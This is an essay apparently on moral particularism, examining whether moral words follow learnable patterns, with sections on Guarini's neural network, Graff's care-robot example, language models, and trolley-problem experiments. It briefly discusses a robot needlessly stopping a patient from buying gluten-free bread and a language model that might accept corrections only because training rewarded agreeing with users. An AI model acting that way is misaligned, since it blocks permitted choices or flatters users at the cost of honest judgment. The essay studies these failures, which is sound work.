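1. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.
2. People learn moral words from a finite number of examples.
3. People go on to apply those words correctly to acts they have never met before.
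4. So the acts to which a moral word applies share a non-moral pattern, and learners have latched on to it.

Supervenience by itself gives only an enormous table that pairs each complete description of a case with a verdict, and McKeever and Ridge report general agreement that such a table is not a set of moral principles. The argument is interesting because it adds premises about learning. Nobody has seen the whole table, so people who judge new cases correctly must be relying on something shorter.

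The acts could follow a pattern without all sharing a single feature. Wittgenstein said that games have nothing in common except overlapping resemblances. Tennis might resemble badminton in one way, badminton resemble chess in another, and chess resemble patience in a third. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that every game then has at least one feature from a certain list, and that this too is a pattern, though perhaps an enormously complex one. Unlike a list of games, a list of features would let someone recognize a game invented later.

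They add that if right acts had no pattern, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" as consistently as they do. In moral arguments, people also expect verdicts to depend on non-moral similarities between acts. Those who defend abortion, for example, have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and those who call contraception unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles.

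Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends particularists against this argument. He takes one objection from the philosopher Jay Garfield, who held that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear. But nobody has produced a convincing statement of what all games share, let alone all wrong acts. The Canberra philosophers can reply that people often follow patterns they can't state. For example, someone may see that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Tsu is right that the Canberra philosophers still need to explain how people learn a complex pattern that nobody can state.

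He also offers accounts of learning that don't rely on a common feature. In the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. Rosch concluded that people learn the features of typical members of a category, which other members may lack. Another account draws on John Horty's work on default reasoning. Someone who has the concept of a bird may know a default, "birds fly", and the exceptions that defeat it, such as penguins.

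These may well be better accounts of how people learn, but they still rely on patterns. "Count it as a bird if it is similar enough to a typical bird" is a rule, once someone specifies how to measure similarity. A finite list of defaults and exceptions is also a rule. If cruel acts followed either kind of rule, a learner could generalize from examples to new cases even if the acts had no feature in common.

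Tsu's example of jade has the same weakness. People use the word "jade" for both jadeite and nephrite, minerals that differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu infers that people can consistently apply one word to things that differ greatly in nature, and he dismisses "either jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial pattern. It isn't trivial for a learner, because somebody who can recognize both minerals can classify a newly mined piece, which she couldn't do from a list of the pieces in a museum.

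Tsu makes better use of McDowell's idea that people who share a form of life group the acts together, and that the grouping may not exist apart from those people. In Tsu's example, an elderly man dresses in colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker sees an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still have no idea why anyone calls them pious.

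This explains why the foreigner finds the word hard, but it doesn't show that there is nothing for him to learn. If the locals mostly agree about new cases, then certain scenes regularly produce a certain response in people with their upbringing. That regularity is a pattern, even if only someone who shared the upbringing, or closely imitated its effects, could follow it. McDowell could rightly reply that people make mistakes, so a pattern in what they *call* pious needn't be a pattern in what *is* pious. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith are trying to explain how people come to use the word, and the pattern in people's responses explains much of that.

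Väyrynen grants, for the sake of argument, that an outsider who knew which acts people call cruel, and which they don't, might be unable to apply the word correctly to new acts without understanding it. But he thinks the same is true of many non-moral words. Philosophers have struggled to analyse even "horse" and "red" in other terms, and "painful" seems no easier. Biologists' terms for bodily structures may not match any pattern at the level of genes, because knocking out a gene sometimes has no effect on development. So if moral concepts are shapeless, they are not the only ones, and Väyrynen argues that their shapelessness would not support holism or particularism. Even if lies and thefts had no non-moral resemblance, it could still be true that each is wrong, other things being equal.

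If he is right, McDowell's point gives us much less reason to doubt that moral words can be learned from examples. Children learn "red" and "horse" without a definition in other terms, so a learner might pick up "cruel" without one too. But children can see red things, so their success doesn't show that a learner who has only non-moral descriptions to work from will also succeed.

### Counting the possible rules

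Tsu objects that Jackson, Pettit and Smith assume a measure of similarity, without supplying one, when they say that right acts without a pattern would be a mess. Jadeite and nephrite, for example, are alike by some measures and different by others. Likewise, whether right acts form a pattern will depend on which similarities count. A learner also has to treat some similarities as more important than others, and a small calculation shows why.

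An act can be described by *k* yes-or-no features, such as whether it breaks a promise. An additive rule gives each feature one weight, as in the scores for the broken promise, so a learner has to find only *k* numbers. If features can interact without restriction, the rule may give a separate verdict for every combination, or *profile*, of features. Each new feature doubles the number of profiles, so *k* features produce 2^*k*. A compromise is to keep the *k* weights and add one for each pair of features, which applies when both are present.

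| Features (*k*) | Weights in an additive rule | Weights if pairs can interact | Possible profiles (2^*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,576 |

The story about the promise involves whether an act breaks a promise, whether it saves a life, and whether it causes more deaths. It gives verdicts on three of the eight possible combinations of these features. If the other five could each be wrong or not wrong independently, then 2^5 = 32 complete rules fit the story. Half of those rules classify an act with none of the three features, such as going for a walk, as wrong.

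If the true rule is additive, and an act is wrong exactly when its total is below zero, then the walk isn't wrong, because it scores zero. Breaking a promise must have a negative weight, because it was wrong by itself. Saving a life must have a positive weight, because it made up for the broken promise, and causing more deaths must have a negative one, because it reversed the verdict again. These signs settle every profile except that of an act which saves a life and causes more deaths without breaking a promise, because in the story the broken promise might have been what brought the total below zero. Only two of the 32 rules are left, even though the learner has seen no new cases.

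The difference is far greater with twenty features. Suppose the team building a predictor for home-care robots recorded twenty features for each of its nine thousand training cases. Even if no two cases had the same profile, they would cover less than 1% of the profiles. For every rule that fits all nine thousand cases and labels a profile outside them wrong, another rule fits the cases equally well and differs only in labeling that profile acceptable. If all rules are equally likely, the nine thousand verdicts don't help predict the verdict on the new case.

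So a learner needs a *bias*, a tendency to expect some patterns and not others before seeing the examples. The pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 had a bias as well, but a different one from his teacher's. A bias can also be wrong. Someone who expects reasons to add up will never learn Dancy's drug example, even after seeing every case in it. Assume that everything in view is red or blue, and that a positive total means "believe it is red". Let *c* be the starting score, *a* the weight of a red look and *b* the weight of having taken the drug:

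- A red look without the drug should give "red", so *c* + *a* > 0.
- A blue look with the drug should give "red", so *c* + *b* > 0.
- A blue look without the drug should give "blue", so *c* < 0.
- A red look with the drug should give "blue", so *c* + *a* + *b* < 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives 2*c* + *a* + *b* > 0, and adding the last two gives 2*c* + *a* + *b* < 0, so no weights satisfy all four. One more weight, applied only when the red look and the drug occur together, fixes this. For example, *c* = −1, *a* = 2, *b* = 2 and −4 for the combination give the right answer in all four cases. To learn this sort of holism, a learner therefore needs to pick up interactions, as neural networks can, but it doesn't need a separate verdict for each of a million profiles.

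This arithmetic is not evidence that morality has no pattern, because the number of rules that could be true has no bearing on which one is. Correct verdicts on all 1,048,576 profiles might follow from a handful of weights and a few dozen interactions, or from a single short principle, such as a utilitarian one. It might also be that no rule shorter than the full table produces them, in which case nobody could have learned them from examples.

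Jackson, Pettit and Smith can say that people evidently have learned them. Their case is strong for ordinary life, where people who grew up with different examples agree about many new acts. Such agreement would be very surprising unless people had similar biases and used moral words with a good deal of regularity. But the argument also requires that people apply the words correctly, and agreement shows only that their biases match.

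It is also unclear how wide a range of new cases people can judge well. McKeever and Ridge argue that a wise person can judge a full range of novel circumstances only if there are a finite number of possible reasons, which a finite number of other conditions switch on or off in regular ways. Schroeder objects that this assumes too much about how wide-ranging practical wisdom is. Others think moral wisdom is a skill that works in a great many circumstances but can fail in utterly novel ones. A pattern that explained such a skill would have to cover the cases people judge well, but it might yield no verdict, or a bad one, on very different cases.

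## Guarini's neural network: whether learning without written rules escapes the objection

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument required particularists to explain how anyone learns to recognize right acts if no principle connects them. Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He granted that people may learn moral concepts from instances, but denied that this requires the instances to be alike in ways that only a believer in principles can accept. He also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how such learning works. Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion with a small network in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006).

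A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its *weight*, which training adjusts. A unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. All of this follows rules, but as Guarini points out, they aren't moral rules. The same rules could be used to teach a network to tell apples from pears.

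The philosopher Paul Churchland had similar hopes for neural networks. In *Rules*, he argues that if moral knowledge were an enormous stock of rules, no living creature could find and apply the relevant ones in time to act. He thinks moral knowledge is more like the skill of a pianist or a chess master.

### Jack, Jill and 22 training cases

*How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?* (Luthra, 2018) describes how Guarini built his cases. In each, the actor and the recipient were Jack or Jill, and the action was killing or allowing to die. A training case could also include a motive, such as revenge or making money, or a consequence, such as an end to extreme suffering, but not both. Guarini polled 60 students in his ethics class on which cases were acceptable and used their verdicts as labels. He trained the network on 22 cases and tested it on 62.

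The network read each case one phrase at a time. For "Jill kills Jack out of revenge", it took in "Jill", then "kills" and so on, combining each new phrase with a copy of its internal state from the previous step.

Luthra reports that the network gave plausible answers to new cases, including cases of suicide, which the original training set had left out. The result on suicide may be less impressive than it sounds, because a network that ignored the names would give "Jack kills Jack" the same verdict as "Jack kills Jill". If the students also gave both cases the same verdict, the network could have matched them without distinguishing suicide from murder.

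The network also had some success with cases that had both a motive and a consequence, but it went wrong when a bad motive came with a good consequence. In one test case, Jill kills Jack out of revenge, which saves many innocent people. The network classified this as acceptable, although the students had judged it unacceptable.

A learner that adds up scores could make this mistake. Suppose it scores killing as *k*, revenge as *r* and saving many innocent people as *s*, and calls an act acceptable if the total is above zero. It has learned that killing out of revenge is unacceptable, so *k* + *r* < 0, and that killing to save many innocent people is acceptable, so *k* + *s* > 0. These inequalities don't determine whether *k* + *r* + *s* is above zero. If *k* = −1, *r* = −1 and *s* = 3, the total is 1 and Jill's act is acceptable. If *r* is −4 instead, the total is −2 and her act is unacceptable,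 though the verdicts on the two simpler cases are unchanged. Jill's case combines all three features, and the training cases contained no information about how to combine them.

Guarini then fixed this mistake by adding six training cases that had both motives and consequences. The new network's verdict on Jill matched the students'. But the network had learned how these particular students combine motives with consequences. A consequentialist might say that Jill did the right thing for a terrible reason, and the students couldn't say that because they could only choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

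### Changing a verdict

Guarini also asked how someone who doesn't use principles could discover that one of her verdicts was mistaken and then revise it. He concluded that non-trivial classification without principles might be possible, but that reclassification is more problematic.

If the students labeled a case wrongly, training teaches the network to reproduce their mistake. Guarini could change the label and retrain the network, but somebody would first have to decide which label to change.

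A later version of the network illustrates the difficulty better. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, uses an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up and find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman who is pregnant because of rape may have an abortion. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, while abortion kills. Guarini trained the network on this view, so that it accepted letting someone die to escape an imposed burden but rejected killing for the same purpose.

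Guarini then examined how the network represented cases internally. It had 24 *hidden units* between its inputs and its output, so it represented each case as 24 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 24-dimensional space. In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had been trained to. But the case was closer to the permissible cases, on a measure of distance that allows for how widely each group is spread. Guarini suggests that something similar may happen in people who oppose abortion after rape and are then surprised by the force of Thomson's example.

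The network has no equivalent of what such a person does next. Guarini says that it cannot offer reasons to itself or to anyone else. A further process would have to detect that the case lies oddly close to the permissible ones, assess whether the difference between killing and letting die justifies the different verdict, and change the verdict if it doesn't.

Luthra takes the 2006 simulations to show that principles are necessary. That seems too strong, since somebody who changes her mind about abortion because of the violinist example has compared two cases, and Guarini denies that such comparisons have to rest on an exceptionless rule. She does need a view about which differences between the cases matter. Guarini thinks such views, and his network's behaviour, are best described by *contributory standards*, another name for pro tanto rules. This is close to Ross's position, and Dancy rejects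 it. A network with such a small vocabulary provides little evidence about whether Ross or Dancy is right about morality, and Guarini himself calls it crude and toy-like.

### Whether weights are rules

Guarini distinguishes agreeing with a rule, as the Earth's orbit agrees with the law of gravity, from consulting one, as a judge consults the law before giving a verdict. According to Guarini, his network agreed with the rules that a bad intention is enough to make an act unacceptable and that killing always contributes to an act's wrongness, but it consulted neither.

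Guarini's network gives Dancy a small example of the learning without moral rules that he wanted, in the sense that the network consulted none. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that there must be a pattern for learners to pick up, not that learners consult rules, and a network needs a pattern as much as a child does. If Guarini had randomly shuffled the students' verdicts among all the cases, the network might still have learned the 22 training cases, but its answers to the other 62 would have been no better than guesses.

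For people who want to build verdict predictors, the more important question is whether networks avoid McDowell's objection. He objected to codes that people write, and nobody writes a network's weights. Joris Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, argues that networks fail to avoid the objection, but explains why they look promising. A finite set of rules can mention only types of feature that recur. Graff follows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in thinking that some of what matters morally cannot recur, such as the particular history that two friends share. A network can extract relevant features from raw input without being given a list of them in advance, and it can spread what it has learned over many units.

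Guarini's network received cases that somebody had already reduced to phrases such as "out of revenge", and calling the people whose lives are saved "innocents" is arguably a moral judgment in itself. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a network could find the morally relevant features of a situation that nobody has described for it.

The idea that a network avoids having a code also faces an obvious objection. A trained network is finite, and anyone with enough time and paper could work out its output for any input by following the program step by step. Guarini's later network had six possible motives and eight possible consequences. With at most one of each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 504 possible cases, and a printed list of 504 verdicts could replace the network for those cases.

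Whether this matters depends on what one means by saying that ethics can't be codified. If it means that no finite statement in non-moral terms sorts right acts from wrong ones, a network that got every case right from non-moral descriptions would prove it false. (A network much shorter than a table of every case would also have found the sort of pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue for.)

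If the claim that ethics can't be codified means only that there is no rulebook people could use, the network's success would not be evidence against it. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini calls standards of limited length and complexity *surveyable*. The weights of a large network are not surveyable. Particularists could even welcome the network as an example of good judgment without surveyable standards, though people might still need principles where a network doesn't.

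McDowell predicted that applying any code mechanically would, in some cases, strike its author as wrong. A network that gave the right verdict in every case would be a counterexample if its weights counted as a code. But there is good reason to think he didn't mean to include anything like weights. He allowed that a physiological mechanism might give someone grounds to expect that a pupil told to keep adding 2 won't write 1004 after 1000. If every finite mechanism that produced the right verdicts were a code, one virtuous person's brain, which is also finite, would be enough to refute him.

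Calling weights "rules" also stretches the word. People can cite a rule, explain it, misapply it and hold one another to it, but they can't do any of this with a weight of −0.37 on the connection between two hidden units. By itself, that weight isn't about killing, promises or anything else.

So McDowell's thesis is best understood as a claim about rules that people could state and follow, and a network that got every case right wouldn't refute it. But then the thesis also gives no reason to expect networks to fail on new cases. Anyone who expects them to fail needs a different argument, and the example of the strange pupil suggests one.

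### Learning from labels alone

Like McDowell, Graff holds that people extend examples to new cases in the same way because they share a form of life, which Graff divides into a common biology and a common upbringing. Children naturally look where a finger points. They can imagine how an act seems to the person it affects, and when a parent tells them off, the parent's tone and comparisons help them see what was wrong with what they did. A network gets only a label, such as "wrong" or "wrong to degree *x*".

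Graff accepts that a network could, in principle, do the right thing as often as a good person, or more often, but argues that nobody could reliably predict this. When people judge whether someone is morally competent, they consider her reasons and how she gives them as well as her record. If she breaks a promise, for example, it matters whether she tried to call it off first. Graff thinks people could judge a network only by its record, which may not show how it will handle new cases, just as the strange pupil had a perfect record up to 1000 before going wrong.

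In Graff's example, a care robot looks after a patient who must avoid gluten but sometimes forgets. The robot correctly learns from training examples to step in when he tries to order bread. A person would understand that the point is to protect him from gluten, but the robot may have learned only to respond to things that look like bread. If gluten-free bread becomes available, the robot will needlessly stop him from buying it. Graff also mentions image classifiers that correctly identify a picture of a panda but label it a gibbon after a change that means nothing to a human viewer.

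Graff gives two reasons to doubt that a larger training set would solve this, even though it largely has for recognizing images and generating text. First, a photograph contains everything an image classifier has to work with, but what matters in a moral situation may include a tone of voice or a memory two people share, and it is very hard to put all of that in a training example. Second, society keeps changing. When a technology is new, as recreational drones once were, people generally grasp intuitively when it matters morally, but there is no reason to expect a network trained on older cases to respond as they do.

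For these reasons, Graff would limit machines to narrow public tasks, such as deciding which patients to treat first in a disaster. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for this, partly because people want the decision to be impersonal. Even for these tasks, Graff prefers systems that are at least partly rule-based to systems that have only learned from examples.

This is a good argument against relying on anything like Guarini's network. Guarini's later experiments give some support to Graff's point about labels. His networks always learned faster when he gave them a verdict with each phrase instead of waiting until the end of the case, and some could not learn at all without this. If the verdict changes when the network reaches "in self-defence", the change is a clue that this phrase made the difference, which is a very crude version of what a parent does by pointing.

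But the argument doesn't show that a system's record is worthless. Taken strictly, the doubt about continuing a series applies to every prediction from past cases, including the prediction that bread will continue to nourish us. People reasonably trust many instruments that share none of human biology, once they have tested them in varied conditions. Graff's better point is that future moral cases may be unlike the tested ones. How serious this is depends on how a particular system learned and on what else people can find out about it.

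### Language models and correction in words

Large language models learn from far more than labels. Their training text includes people explaining why something was wrong, making and rejecting excuses, and asking "How would you feel?" A model that has learned from text about coeliac disease has almost certainly also learned from text about gluten-free bread, so it is unlikely to confuse the two the way Graff's robot does. Developers can also train a model on explanations of how it should behave, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution.

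Much of the form of life that Cavell described, such as what people find outrageous, shows in what they write, and a program that predicts their writing well has to pick up some of it. But people seldom write down what is too obvious to mention, and a transcript leaves out most of a speaker's tone of voice. If a language model does continue the series differently from us, it will probably do so in places like these, where people leave something out of the text because everybody already knows what to do.

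Graff might reply that a model still lacks our biology, so it has never been hungry or embarrassed. That is true, but neither McDowell nor Graff says how much of human nature a learner needs to share. People who have never felt pain can learn a lot about when inflicting it is cruel. But they have had a human upbringing, so their success is only weak evidence about a system that has never felt pain or had such an upbringing.

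Language models also give reasons, which Graff treats as an important sign of moral competence. A model can give a sensible answer when asked why the robot should not have told Annie's son, or when asked to consider the situation from Annie's point of view. If conversational behaviour is what matters, current models show many of the signs that Graff says networks lack. But if those signs count only when they come from a shared biology, no behaviour could qualify a machine, and Graff's argument no longer depends on how networks learn.

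A less dogmatic argument for giving a model's reasons less weight than a person's concerns its training. A model has learned from an enormous number of examples of people justifying their verdicts, so it could produce a good justification whether or not the same considerations had produced its verdict. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a child who gives a good reason for an unfamiliar verdict has usually seen far fewer examples to imitate. A better test is whether a model's stated reasons predict its verdicts in other cases. If its reason for the robot keeping quiet is that Annie is lucid, its verdict ought to change when she is confused.

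Graff's claim about correction needs a similar revision. Graff says that a network's moral mistakes can only be corrected by retraining it with more examples, and that it can't confirm that it has understood them. A user can tell a language model that the bread is gluten-free, or that the daughter it suggested calling is the person Annie is afraid of, and the model can revise its advice and explain the change. This resembles the reclassification that Guarini's network couldn't do. For example, a user could describe the violinist case to a model that condemns abortion after rape, and ask whether it would keep its verdicts on both cases.

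But a correction in conversation doesn't normally change the model's weights. Unless the system stores the correction somewhere, the next user will get the same model that made the mistake, whereas a person who understands a correction usually remembers it. A model might also accept a correction only because its training rewarded agreeing with users. One could test this by giving it a bad correction, such as "Annie is old, so her wishes don't count", and seeing whether it refuses.

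Graff also overlooks the evidence people can get by looking inside a system, as opposed to checking its record or talking to it. Guarini examined his network's hidden units and found that a case it classified as impermissible lay closer to the permissible ones, which nobody could have learned from its output for that case. McDowell's parenthesis about physiology leaves room for this sort of evidence. If an engineer looked inside the care robot and found that its decision depended on the shape of the loaf, she would know about the mistake before any gluten-free bread was on sale. Large language models are much harder to interpret than 24 hidden units, and researchers can so far explain only part of what happens inside them, but people still have more than statistics to rely on.

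Graff's argument therefore gives much weaker grounds for caution about language models than about networks like Guarini's. It doesn't show that language models will judge new cases differently from people, and Graff never claimed that they must, so tests on new cases can provide considerable evidence of whether they do.

### Whether truths about value fit together

Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a different reason for doubt, one about ethics itself rather than what machines lack. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that true things are connected in a "relatively simple web" that lies don't fit into. If so, a language model could in principle use the truths in its training data to work out missing ones and correct mistakes.

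Queloz calls truths *systematic* if they are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict one another, and coherent, meaning that they support one another, so that one can infer some from others. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A grid of nine squares contains exactly one x, which isn't in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row. Someone who knows this can infer that the x isn't in the right-hand column. Systematic truths also make it easier to detect errors. Witnesses who have agreed on a false story may fool a detective for a while, but the story is likely to conflict eventually with something she has established independently.

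Value pluralists, who think there are several basic values that can conflict, doubt that truths about value fit together in this way. Suppose it is good to be honest with a dying friend and good to spare him distress. Someone who can't do both can't infer which to choose from the fact that both are good. Queloz argues that, insofar as truths about value are not systematic, it will be harder for language models to generalize beyond their training data in ethics than in a subject like geography.

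He is careful to say "harder" rather than "impossible", and there are several reasons to think the obstacle is smaller than it looks. One is that a learner can fill gaps without inferring one truth from another. That somebody likes coffee and hates olives doesn't entail anything about whether she likes anchovies, but a program with data on the tastes of a million people may predict quite well whether she does, because tastes are correlated. Moral verdicts could be like this, with similar cases getting similar verdicts even though no verdict follows from the others.

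Moral truths also seem to support one another to some extent. Thomson's violinist argument wouldn't persuade anyone if a verdict about one case had no bearing on another. A pluralist can accept that such arguments often work and still deny that they would ever settle every conflict between values.

The argument also applies less to predicting verdicts than to getting them right. What people would say about the dying friend is a fact about them, and it is connected with their upbringing, their religion and their answers to similar questions. A model can use all of this to predict their answers, even if there is no truth about whether honesty matters more than comfort. Queloz reports that an older model, GPT-3.5, assigned probabilities of about 59% to "dog", 19% to "cat" and less than 1% to "horse" as continuations of "the best type of pet is a". These may be good predictions of what people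 write, but they are not evidence that dogs are the best pets.

Queloz's argument is strongest for new kinds of cases, such as the message that Annie's avatar sends while she objects. A model could extend the pattern of earlier verdicts to favour either her values or her words. And if respecting her values and respecting her words are separate goods that nothing ranks, neither the model nor a wise nurse could infer the right answer from other moral truths. Somebody would have to decide, and Queloz thinks people need to play a greater part in deciding questions that truths about value don't settle.

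## Trolley problems: whether an inborn moral grammar explains judgment of new cases

People who grew up with different examples still agree about many new acts, so they must share some bias about which moral patterns to expect. Some philosophers and psychologists argue that much of this bias comes from an inborn *universal moral grammar*, a set of unconscious rules and concepts that lets people judge acts roughly as an unconscious grammar lets speakers judge sentences.

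### The comparison with language

The philosopher John Rawls compared moral knowledge to knowledge of grammar in 1971. *Reviving Rawls Linguistic Analogy* traces the reasoning behind this comparison to the linguist Noam Chomsky. An English speaker can tell at once that "the cat that the dog chased ran away" is a sentence and that "the cat the that dog chased ran away" isn't, though she has probably met neither before and may not be able to state the rule. Chomsky argued that what children hear is too limited and too messy for them to work out such rules unaided, so part of the knowledge must be inborn. This is the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail each defended the idea that moral knowledge is also partly inborn, and the psychologist Marc Hauser made it widely known.

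The moral version of the argument starts from the fact that people quickly reach similar verdicts on cases they have never met. They usually can't state a rule that would produce those verdicts, and nobody taught them one. Parents say "don't hit your sister", not "harm that you merely foresee is easier to justify than harm that you make use of". If people follow a rule that they were not taught and did not work out from examples, most of it must be innate. The claim that they couldn't have worked it out from examples is the step most open to challenge.

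Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, applied the idea to one component of moral knowledge, the ability to tell permissible acts from impermissible ones. They distinguish the *operative* principles that produce a person's judgments from the *express* principles she offers when asked to explain them. In three experiments with 125 men and women aged 18 to 60, participants largely agreed about which acts were permissible but gave widely divergent explanations. They often seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were and by how a small change of wording could shift them.

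### From a story to a verdict

The cases come from the philosopher Philippa Foot and from Thomson, who also devised the violinist example. In *Bystander*, a runaway train is heading for five men. Someone can throw a switch to divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In *Footbridge*, the only way to save the five is to throw a man off a bridge into the train's path. Most people accept the first act and reject the second, although each kills one man and saves five.

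Mikhail's model starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a person does one thing *by* doing another. The bystander turns the train by throwing the switch, and saves the five by turning the train. The listener puts these acts in order of time and cause to build what Mikhail calls an *act tree*. She also has to work out what the agent is trying to do, which the story may not mention. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, point out that many theories of moral judgment ignore this problem or assume a solution without evidence. A natural solution is to presume that someone whose act has both a good and a bad effect is aiming at the good one. Whatever leads from the agent's first movement to that good effect is then a means, and whatever branches off is a side effect.

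Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, sets out the two trees as follows.

| Place in the tree | Bystander | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throwing the switch; turning the train | Touching the man; throwing him; causing the train to hit him (each a battery) |
| End | Preventing the train from killing the five | Preventing the train from killing the five |
| Side effects | Causing the train to hit the man (a battery); killing him (a homicide) | Killing him (a homicide) |

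The grammar contains bans on homicide and *battery*, a legal term for harmful contact with another person's body. It also contains the *principle of double effect*, which sometimes lifts these bans. In Mikhail's formulation, an otherwise forbidden act may be permissible if four conditions hold: the agent doesn't directly intend the forbidden act itself, she directly intends only the good effects, the good effects outweigh the bad, and she has no morally better alternative.

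In Bystander, the act is permissible because the battery and the homicide are both side effects, five lives outweigh one, and there is no better option. In Footbridge, three batteries are means rather than side effects, so the first condition fails and the bans on battery and homicide still apply.

The man's death is a side effect in both trees. The plan would still have worked if the man on the bridge had stopped the train and survived with broken bones. Critics of double effect have long complained that an agent could always claim to have intended only the impact and not the death. Mikhail's model avoids this complaint because its verdict depends on the impact, which the agent can't deny intending.

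Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, divides battery further into a voluntary act, an intention to bring about harmful or offensive contact, and harmful contact itself. Consent and legal privilege, such as self-defence, are defences considered afterwards. He asks whether other animals might share the basic ban, while the defences are perhaps unique to humans. The elements of battery are mostly non-moral, and an outsider could check for them without understanding the word "wrong".

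The model therefore addresses a step that people had to do for Guarini's network, picking out what mattered in each case. Nothing in the story of the footbridge mentions a battery or a means, and Mikhail tries to explain how a listener gets from the story to those categories. (She still starts from a description in words, which is a long way from seeing a train.)

### The trolley experiments

In an early experiment with 40 people, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke found a very large difference between the two cases in how many people called the act permissible. Mikhail gives a chi-squared value of 29.0, which for two groups of 20 corresponds to a gap of about 85 percentage points. One participant wrote that the end result was the same in both cases and described being "intrigued with how to reconcile them".

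*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) later reported a much larger study, which collected answers from some 5,000 visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test between September 2003 and January 2004. In its version of the first case, a passenger named Denise can turn the train, and 89% of participants judged this permissible. In the second, Frank can shove a heavy man off a footbridge, and 11% judged that permissible. These figures use only the first scenario each person saw, which left 2,646 people.

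The researchers also asked 597 people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's to explain the difference. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions to the story. Of the remaining 330, 70% failed to give a sufficient justification, even though any factual difference between the cases counted, including the agent's sex. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, 41% succeeded, compared with 27% of the others.

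This is good evidence that many people can't explain their own verdicts, but weaker evidence that the principle of double effect produced those verdicts. In some of the discarded answers, participants objected that a man's body couldn't stop a train. Anyone who believed this had a strong reason to reject Frank's act that was unrelated to the distinction between means and side effects.

People can also state some of the principles that seem to guide them. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, tested three: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Their participants, who judged 32 scenarios each, generally cited the principles about action and contact to justify their judgments, but not the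 one about means. So the comparison with grammar holds best for the principle about means, and the case for a hidden rule depends heavily on how much of people's moral judgment that principle explains.

A rival explanation is that people are horrified by the idea of shoving someone off a bridge. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that "personal" dilemmas like this one produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than impersonal ones did. Mikhail replies that 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas they used describe what a lawyer would recognize as battery or murder, while the impersonal ones are a mix that includes tax evasion and insider trading. He thinks people first classify an act, unconsciously, and then react emotionally to it. He is surely right that people have to understand that a man is being thrown to his death before they can be horrified by it,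 but that understanding doesn't require a moral grammar that is inborn or that includes the principle of double effect.

### Pushing, looping and asking twice

Denise's case differs from Frank's in at least three ways. Frank uses the man as a means, touches him, and creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a pair of cases to isolate the first difference. Ned can turn the train onto a side track that loops back towards the five, and the body of a heavy man on the side track will stop it. Oscar can do the same, but a heavy object will stop the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Neither Ned nor Oscar touches anyone. Of 2,612 people, 56% judged Ned's act permissible and 72% judged Oscar's so.

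The difference is in the predicted direction, but it has shrunk from 78 points to 16. Most people accepted Ned's act, even though Ned, like Frank, uses a man's body as a means, which the grammar Mikhail describes should forbid.

Later researchers didn't always find even the small difference. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) compares four results for this pair. Mikhail found 48% approval for using the man and 62% for the version with the object, close to Hauser's gap. But Zimmerman found 89% approval for both versions, and May found 77% for both. Approval of essentially the same act ranged from 48% to 89%, so a predictor that matched one study's participants could be badly wrong about another's. Some of this variation may come from wording, since most studies in the field used slightly different materials, and some may come from differences between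 the participants.

Feltz and May combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. People judged harm more severely when it was a means rather than a side effect, but most of the effect depended on personal contact. When the same people rated both kinds of case, the average gap was 0.71 standard deviations if the harm used as a means involved contact and 0.24 if it didn't. When different people rated each kind, the gaps were 0.99 and 0.41.

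Feltz and May offer several explanations for this. Perhaps contact draws attention to the fact that somebody is being used, which is what people object to. Contact would then resemble one of Dancy's enabling conditions, or having one's eyes open when judging a colour. Or, as Greene suggests, people may have an alarm that responds to typical violence, in which contact and use as a means usually occur together. Feltz and May reject the view that the distinction plays no role, because a small effect remains without contact, and that seems fair. But a small average tendency is not much like a rule of grammar, which English speakers apply to nearly every sentence.

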